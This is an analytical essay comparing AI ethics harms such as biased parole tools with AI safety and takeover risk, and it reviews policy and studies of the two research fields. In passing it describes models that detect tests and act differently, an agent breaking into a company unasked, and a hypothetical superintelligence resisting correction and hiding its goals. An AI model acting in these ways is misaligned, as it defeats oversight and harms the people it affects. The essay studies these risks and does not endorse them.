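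Freezing the weights helps. If a tool would release 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, a few hundred test cases from each group would be enough to reveal the gap, but someone would still have to decide whether it is unfair.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 prisoners in group A would commit no further crime if released, compared with 500 of the 1,000 in group B. A tool that predicted every case correctly would release 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. To release 55 per cent of each group, it would have to keep in prison 50 people from group A who would commit no further crime, and release 50 from group B who would. An auditor who wants equal release rates will call the perfect tool biased, while one who wants equal accuracy will not. The problem is harder with real records, because they show arrests rather than crimes.

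The risk of takeover is harder to measure than bias, partly because AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. A model can behave differently in tests even when its weights are frozen, but freezing them lets researchers alter the model's internal activity until it treats the test as real, which they can't do with a person.

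Rare behaviour is also hard to find in tests. If an AI agent does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over a million real tasks, the agent would misbehave about 100 times. A small sample reveals a bias that affects many decisions, but it can easily miss rare behaviour, and a takeover could begin with a single act.

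Neither difficulty is unique to takeover, though. A chatbot that encourages one user in 100,000 to self-harm is just as hard to catch, and its conversations are private. A language model that assesses prisoners might also recognise an audit for bias. How well people can measure a harm depends on how often it happens and whether the system can tell that someone is checking, and both vary within each subject.

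### What people can undo

Errors do limited damage if people keep finding and correcting them. Suppose a parole tool wrongly keeps 1,000 people in prison in its first year, and an annual audit halves that number every year after. The total (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on) never exceeds 2,000, however long the tool stays in use. After a takeover, people could no longer make such corrections.

Many present harms are irreversible for their victims. Wrongly imprisoned people don't get their years back, and making a chatbot safer doesn't help someone who has already died. Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Hinton calls such releases "crazy" because anyone can fine-tune the copies to do harm. But copies of a model that is biased against some group of job applicants can't be recalled either.

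After an AI system causes a wrongful imprisonment or a death, courts, journalists and engineers can still find out what went wrong and change the system. A takeover would remove that ability. This is the best reason for treating takeover separately, but it also applies when people use AI to seize power. A government that won an election with AI propaganda might abolish elections and use AI to stay in power permanently. Citizens could then no longer correct their rulers, but humans would still be in charge. Distinguishing AI takeover from every other harm therefore requires asking both whether people can recover control and who has it.

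This reason also concerns the outcome, so it does not tell researchers which of today's failures could lead there.

### Who gets hurt and what helps

A takeover could hurt everyone, unlike bias, which hurts particular groups. Häggström suggests that this difference may be why some AI ethicists dismiss the risk of takeover. He says many of them see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger that would kill everybody is hard to understand in those terms. He calls this speculation and gives no evidence of how common such thinking is.

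A takeover also probably would not affect everyone equally. If it were gradual, people who live on wages would probably lose their influence well before people who own shares in AI companies. And some of AI's harms already affect nearly everyone, such as carbon emissions from the power it uses.

AI ethics and AI safety may also differ in whether they focus on people alive now or on future generations. Many AI safety researchers have a background in *longtermism*, the view that the huge number of people who may live in the future should strongly influence what we do today. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety but is less keen on using it in public debate. He argues that if AI could kill everyone within years, people have reason enough to worry about themselves and their families. In his view, AI ethics and AI safety are meant to protect largely the same people.

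The remedies for a biased parole tool include audits, better records and a right of appeal. An appeal works only if a judge can overrule the tool, so it would be useless against a system nobody controls. To prevent a takeover, Hinton wants urgent research into how to stop future systems from "wanting to take control".

However, Hinton's advice about training applies to both problems. He compares training a model to raising a child, who learns mainly by copying what it sees. Chatbots learn from all the text their developers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, and he points out that no sensible parent would use those to teach a child to read. Bender and colleagues also wanted developers to choose training text more carefully, but to prevent different harms. The experiments by Tice and colleagues give some support to Hinton's advice, because small models trained on text about well-behaved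 AI made better choices.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes mental health, child safety and loss of control in one research agenda, but the research it calls for differs between them. To stop chatbots from reinforcing users' harmful beliefs, it recommends broad testing before release, followed by trials and a gradual rollout, as with new medicines. Research on loss of control needs tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The report considers the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images comparatively mature, so the main task there is to get companies to adopt common standards, whereas much of the science on loss of control still has to be done.

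Häggström thinks the two fields share a more basic problem, and agrees with the blogger Scott Alexander that "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". Alexander wrote this soon after ChatGPT's release, when users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for making drugs, despite its developer's efforts to prevent this. Both people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them need companies to learn how to control it. But better control would not help if a company or its customer wanted the racist output.

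### Five cases

The table applies these tests to five cases.

| Case | Who acts | Superhuman ability needed? | Can people measure it? | Can people undo it? | Who gets hurt | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased parole tool | Officials who trust it | No | Yes, once they agree on what counts as bias | They can replace the tool but can't give back lost years | Some groups of prisoners | Audits, appeals, better records |
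| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | The chatbot, in conversation with a user | No | Partly, because cases are rare and private | They can change the chatbot but can't reverse a death | Vulnerable users | Better training, gradual release, monitoring |
| AI election propaganda | People using AI | No | Partly, because its effect on votes is hard to isolate | Usually, if there is another free election | Voters and candidates | Election law, detection, limits on use |
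| Agent that breaks into a company unasked | The agent | No, but it needs expert skill | Partly, because it may behave differently in tests | Mostly, but stolen data may already have spread | The company and its customers | Containment, monitoring, better rewards |
| Superintelligence that resists correction | The system | Yes | Perhaps not, if it hides its goals | Not if it succeeds | Potentially everyone | Alignment and control before anyone relies on it |

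The parole tool and the superintelligence differ in every column, so they are fairly easy to classify. So is propaganda, because someone chose to spread it. The self-harm chatbot and the agent that breaks into a company are much harder to classify.

People usually treat the chatbot as an ethical problem because it harms vulnerable users today. But it is also misaligned, since its developer, and possibly the user, didn't want it to encourage self-harm. The attack on Hugging Face usually falls under AI safety, but it is also a present harm with an identifiable victim, who can ask for compensation. OpenAI could stop its agents, so by that test the attack resembles a wrongful parole decision more than a takeover.

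Both systems learned behaviour that their developers did not want, and a superintelligence might come to resist correction in the same way. But people can still correct both systems, as they can the parole tool. Takeover therefore seems to be a separate outcome that shares some of its causes with ordinary failures. Studying the two together could help researchers use evidence from chatbots and keep in mind that fixing today's failures depends on people staying in control.

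### Whose intentions the system follows

Alignment is more than a technical problem, because an aligned system does what its developers or users intend, and they may intend something wrong. A parole tool that carried out a government's wish to keep one ethnic group in prison would be perfectly aligned with that government's intent but misaligned with human values. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, therefore lists misalignment with human intent separately from misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights.

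Developers and users may also disagree. A user might ask a chatbot for help with self-harm, which its developer has trained it to refuse. Most people would want the chatbot to refuse, but that means putting somebody's idea of what is good for the user above what the user asked for.

Häggström argues for taking the risk of takeover seriously but leaves open which values a superintelligence should have. He says its goals should match human values, or "whatever values it is we want it to pursue" for people's benefit. He also defends the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon, who in his view confuse facts with values. If he is right, intelligence alone won't give a machine good values, so people have to choose which values to train into it.

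They can't always settle the matter by asking what most people want. Suppose a developer surveys the public about what a chatbot should do when a user talks about suicide. It could alert the emergency services, keep talking and suggest a helpline, or end the conversation. Three equal groups rank the options differently:

- One group prefers alerting, then talking, then ending.
- Another prefers talking, then ending, then alerting.
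- The rest prefer ending, then alerting, then talking.

Two-thirds of people then prefer alerting to talking, two-thirds prefer talking to ending, and two-thirds prefer ending to alerting. Whatever the developer chooses, a majority would prefer another option. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Real opinions may not form a cycle, but the developer needs a rule for cases where they do, and people can reasonably disagree about the rule.

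A safety researcher could reply that preventing a takeover requires much less agreement. Nearly everyone would want people to be able to switch off a superintelligence, whatever they think about parole or suicide. I think this is a good reply and a reason to work on keeping systems correctable before trying to give them a complete set of values. But someone has to control the switch, and engineers who can build a correctable system still can't work out from its design who should have the right to correct it. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner would give that owner enormous power, and even "The Off-Switch Game" says that a self-driving car should not obey a toddler.

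### Where institutions draw the line

The largest international review of AI risks classifies them mainly by how they arise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use three groups:

- *Malicious use* covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons.
- *Malfunctions* include both loss of control and everyday failures of reliability, such as invented facts and faulty code.
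- *Systemic risks* come from widespread use, and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

Takeover is therefore in the same group as one of the most familiar faults of chatbots. But a gradual takeover would fit better among the systemic risks, because it could happen without any system malfunctioning.

The 2025 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but they limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that the evidence on these risks is the most uncertain and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, can cover the wider effects. This division is sensible but not exact, since copyright problems can also grow as models get larger and memorise more.

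The British government made a similar distinction when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had previously given some attention to misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025). Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of his department were addressing. It would study weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as possible risks from "the models themselves".

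People can commit fraud and child abuse without a superhuman machine, so the British line groups takeover with serious human crime and separates both from bias. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said bias was left out because the institute's staff were scientists. "They are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination," he said.

The parole example partly supports him, because an auditor can't measure bias without first choosing a standard of fairness. But elected politicians could choose the standard and leave the measuring to scientists. Security research also involves value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government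 agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

European law divides the subjects partly by who has to act. Companies can choose to comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice drafted by 13 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, and the drafters expected there to be between five and 15 such companies. Under the code, these companies must always consider four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Early drafts also named infringement of fundamental rights, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

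The code still includes "discriminatory bias", even after the drafters shortened the list, among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, along with power-seeking and invented facts. Companies also have to consider risks to privacy and non-discrimination when they look for further dangers. The code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with capability, spreads quickly or is hard to reverse. These features are a matter of degree, so they can't classify every harm clearly as systemic or not.

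The AI Act puts a separate duty on some organisations that use AI. Article 27, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. A prison service, for example, would have to do this before using a high-risk parole tool. The division makes practical sense because the prison service knows its prisoners and the developer knows its model. However, a parole tool built on one of the most advanced models could fall under both sets of rules.

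California's law is based on the size of the harm. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to CalMatters, they must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the threshold as death or injury to at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that the law, like the European code, also addresses loss of control.

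The numerical threshold in California's law is easier to apply than a judgment about whether humanity could recover. But an event that injures 50 people is far smaller than a takeover, and a parole tool that wrongly kept thousands in prison would not meet the threshold, because lost liberty is neither an injury nor damage to property. The law is less demanding than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and the California State Assembly describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Publishing a risk assessment helps outsiders see what a company has looked for, but it does not make the company's models easier to control.

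AI companies face the same choice in their own rules. A *safety framework* sets out which severe risks a developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR (2025) has written a template for one, based on the four risks in the European code. A *usage policy* lists what customers may not do with a product. Election propaganda fits in a usage policy because the company can close the account of a campaign that breaks the rules. An agent that breaks into another company unasked has no account to close, so the developer has to prevent this by testing and containing the agent.

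Persuasion belongs in both a company's usage policy and its framework for dangerous capabilities. Häggström notes that it was one of the four main categories in OpenAI's first such framework, published in December 2023. A usage policy can forbid a political campaign from using a model to persuade voters, but it can't stop the model from persuading the company's own staff.

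## The dispute over whether the separation does harm

Hinton presents takeover as one more risk that people should work on. His critics reply that attention, money and legislative time are limited, so treating takeover as a separate and greater danger leaves less for people whom AI is already harming. If they are right, the separation could do harm even if the takeover argument is sound.

### The quarrel of 2023

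The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its open letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" replied within days. They objected that the real harms were already happening and came from the people and companies deploying AI, not from imagined future minds. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

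In May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editors argued in June that talk of extinction suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is causing now. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called such talk a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention.

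Some remarks from the other side made the quarrel worse. When Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the risks Gebru had described, he said that machines replacing people as the leading intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes both men as evidence that the AI safety movement does not count harm to Black people as a catastrophe. Tegmark's remark is true but does not help anyone choose between a certain harm and one that is only possible.

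In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that much of the AI safety movement descends from early twentieth-century eugenics through a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. As Silva summarises their argument, these movements promise a paradise built by superintelligence and warn of an apocalypse caused by it, and the warning makes their members keener to build it first. This could explain why some of the people who most fear superintelligence run companies that are trying to create it, but the history of an idea can't show that the idea is false.

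### How talk of takeover could hurt people

Most critics called takeover a distraction without explaining how it distracted people. Richards and his co-authors did explain, arguing in Noema that institutions can attend to only a few things at once and that people take cues from each other about which things matter, so one frightening topic can push out others.

The research group AlgorithmWatch makes a more detailed case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the way longtermists compare them with present harms. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One would certainly save 10,000 lives, and the other would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the second programme saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first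 is better. But if the government also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the second saves 10 billion lives on average. It would still save far more lives on average than the first if the one-in-a-million figure were a thousand times too high.

Loi and colleagues conclude that this method will always put preventing extinction ahead of reducing present harms, however weak the evidence. It also leaves out rights, which people normally think a government may not violate just because the benefits elsewhere are large enough. And it favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against later threats, but that chain of events is harder to quantify than the danger from a misaligned machine. Loi and colleagues admit that research would be needed to show how common this bias is.

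They also give examples of money and influence. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith once worked, has spent $336 million on AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about existential risk had access to lawmakers, but not that the lawmakers did less about discrimination as a result.

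Bareis and colleagues point out that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice. Yet the code still requires companies to consider privacy and discrimination.

Companies' own rules support the critics' case better. Silva observes that most safety frameworks specify what a company must do when a model becomes too capable at hacking or weapons design, but set no such threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Most frameworks therefore would not require a company to hold back a model, however much worse it treated Black users than others.

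Loi and colleagues also think takeover is a convenient risk for AI companies to worry about. The companies keep their profits unless AI escapes control, in which case profits no longer matter. Funding safety research can also make a company look responsible while it avoids responsibility for what its products do now. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that the largest firms can present themselves as the only ones competent to manage the danger, and so escape competition and privacy law.

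This leaves out what governments might do before a takeover happens. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, helped draft the vetoed Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable. Critics quoted by Bareis and colleagues say that such bills steer the American debate towards speculative threats, but legal liability would be unwelcome to the companies facing it. Talk of takeover can raise a company's prestige but also make regulation more likely, and companies often want the prestige without the regulation.

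### Replies and evidence

Hinton told PBS that he didn't want to distract from other risks, and he gave a practical reason for adding takeover to them. Countries disagree about many uses of AI, and some defence departments want machines that kill. But a takeover would threaten China, America and Europe, so he thought they might cooperate to prevent it, as they did to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In Bennett and Cuevas's transcript, he also proposes spending about as much on controlling AI and limiting its "bad side effects" as on making it more powerful. That money would come from the race to build AI rather than from research on bias.

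The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examined the distraction argument in 2025 as one of several popular arguments against existential risk from AI. The argument depends on a causal claim, that talk of takeover moves resources away from present harms rather than drawing them from unrelated subjects or attracting new ones, and a value judgment, that those resources do less good in their new use. The value judgment depends on how likely a takeover is and whether anyone can reduce the risk, so the distraction argument can't replace the argument about takeover itself.

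A defender also does not need to count future generations. If the chance that AI kills everyone now alive were 5 per cent, a programme that reduced it to 4.9 per cent would save 8 million people on average. The objection about uncertain numbers still applies, because nobody can check the 5 per cent or measure a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point.

It is easier to investigate whether resources have moved. In October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. The British summit on AI safety a few days later is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national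 governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

Charities that study present harms did not obviously lose funding in 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this before the quarrel began. These figures also can't show how much they would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. Fear of one danger from a technology can also make donors more interested in its other dangers.

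In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. The researchers compared how worried people were about each kind of risk.

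The University of Zurich's research summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reports that headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe. But they were still much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, and the headlines did not reduce that concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that frightened readers forget about everything else. It also counts against another of El Louadi's claims, that the public accepts present harms in order to avoid an apocalypse.

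The experiments tested public concern, not funding or legislation. A participant can be very worried about both risks, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. Reading a few headlines may also affect people less than years of news coverage.

Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers. AI ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent, but the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew. Ethics research therefore did not shrink overall as safety research grew, although its share of papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. It might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

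Few of the safety papers were about takeover. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3 per cent, dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. The counts miss some research on takeover because Silva left out preprints and company reports. But if safety research is drawing people away from ethics, most of them are moving to work on existing models.

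### How separate the two research fields are

If the two fields rarely work together, each may miss what the other knows. Roytburg and Miller looked for collaborations in 102,329 papers from twelve conferences (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025). They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified each paper as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed according to which terms it contained, and labelled each author by adding up the terms in all of that author's papers.

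They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to camp, the share would have been about 51 per cent, by a rough calculation from the same figures. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed, 27 per cent were pure safety and 22 per cent were pure ethics.

These results are hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject. By their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the terms in that paper would have made at least one of them a mixed author. The 17 per cent of collaborations between the two fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation apparently assigned to one field or the other. The figure shows that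 most researchers lean towards the same subject as their collaborators, but it doesn't show that they ignore the other one.

The method itself also creates some of the separation it measures. If ten people write only two papers, both together and both about fairness, the method classifies all ten as ethics authors because of those papers, then uses the same papers to count 45 pairs of collaborators within ethics.

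Other measurements in the study show a smaller divide. The researchers counted how many pairs of authors they could link through a chain of at most five collaborations. They could link 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the labels at random. But they could link only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. The most connected 1 per cent of authors appeared in 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two groups, compared with 53 per cent when the labels were random. Most of that dependence on a few people therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

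The choice of terms also matters a great deal. In a trial, the word lists alone wrongly let in 41 per cent of papers for safety and 56 per cent for ethics, so the researchers added the language model to filter papers. The word lists still determined which of the remaining papers counted as mixed. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on racial bias could count as mixed just because it described a test.

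Silva classified many of the same papers by their main subject, using a narrower definition of safety that covers highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control. The table shows how Silva classified the papers in Roytburg and Miller's ethics and safety categories.

| New class | Papers first called ethics | Papers first called safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 27.3% |
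| Reliability and explanation | 4.5% | 31.0% |
| Other machine learning | 9.6% | 32.1% |

The two studies define ethics in mostly the same way, but they define safety differently, mainly because the older one includes research such as making an image classifier work on unfamiliar pictures. A separation between ethics and that kind of engineering is weak evidence of whether ethicists and people who study takeover talk to each other.

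A narrower definition causes other problems. Silva reports that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and that none names Black communities. But the classification instructions put most papers on social bias in language models in the ethics class, so part of this result follows from the definition, as the paper acknowledges. Silva therefore also checked the papers' wording, regardless of class, and found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence of a real difference in how researchers think, though it covers only titles and abstracts.

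In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field, rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, and 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged", meaning they scored below 3 on both measures.

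Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 presented the two fields' concerns side by side with little discussion of their disagreements, 59 tried to connect the fields while addressing those disagreements, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, but only 1.5 per cent of ethics papers did so. The 2023 dispute was much more prominent in the press than in the research.

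"Disengaged" is a misleading name for many of the remaining papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper can score low without any such refusal. A paper on a faster way to detect faulty sensors, for example, may have had no reason to discuss discrimination. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers did mention the other field, usually in passing, so a lower threshold would have produced a much smaller headline figure. The study also doesn't compare these fields with other neighbouring fields, so it is unclear whether the separation is unusual. Perhaps 95 per cent of papers on preventing cancer, for example, hardly discuss research on treating it.

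The scores are uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check of the model's scores. Some separation would probably show up under any reasonable method, since all three studies found it, but neither 83.1 nor 95.4 per cent is a reliable measure of its size.

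### Whether they are one problem

Some researchers reject the choice between the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller argue that a truly safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose to place biased algorithms and loss of control on one scale of unequal power and lost human agency. Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, in which small harms weaken institutions until they collapse, is one way to connect the two.

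Some problems concern both safety and ethics. Several papers in Silva's collection found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot's filter blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, but also wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless requests in standard English and 8 per cent in African American English. A stricter version blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, but its errors rise to 4 and 20 per cent. A safety team would see an improvement, while an ethics team would see the gap between the two groups grow from 6 percentage points to 16. Roytburg and Miller therefore want tests that measure resistance to misuse and fairness together. Such tests would keep either team from overlooking the added unfairness, though people would still have to decide how much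 of it is acceptable.

Both fields also face a problem when many organisations use the same model. Suppose five employers screen applicants with unrelated tools, each of which wrongly rejects a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use copies of one tool, that chance can be as high as 1 in 5. The same arithmetic applies to five AI monitors that each miss 20 per cent of an agent's dangerous actions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on such collective failures among those that engaged with the other field or combined its ideas with their own, so this seems a promising subject for joint work.

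The fields could also share methods. Safety researchers' techniques for examining a model's internal activity might reveal how it comes to treat groups differently, and ethicists have experience involving the public in decisions about what a system should value. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference sessions in which reviewers from both fields judge the papers. They also report engineers' complaint that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model, a problem that closer work between the fields might help fix.

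None of this shows that bias and takeover are the same problem, because harms with a shared cause can need different remedies. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that reducing one harm also reduces the other. They could train some copies of a model to treat groups fairly and test whether those copies, acting as agents, were less likely to seek unauthorised access than copies without that training. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed bad behaviour spreading from one area to another, but the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that good behaviour does not always spread.

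Supporters of joint work would also have to show that it achieves more than two separate projects with the same budget. So far, joint work has mostly been about values and governance. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for working together on shared problems. They accept that merging the communities may be neither possible nor desirable, because independent groups can pursue different ideas.

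Some conflicts would remain even if the two fields merged. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study its biases and makes people less dependent on a few powerful companies, but the weights cannot be recalled if somebody finds a dangerous use for the model. Researchers from both fields could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to publish.
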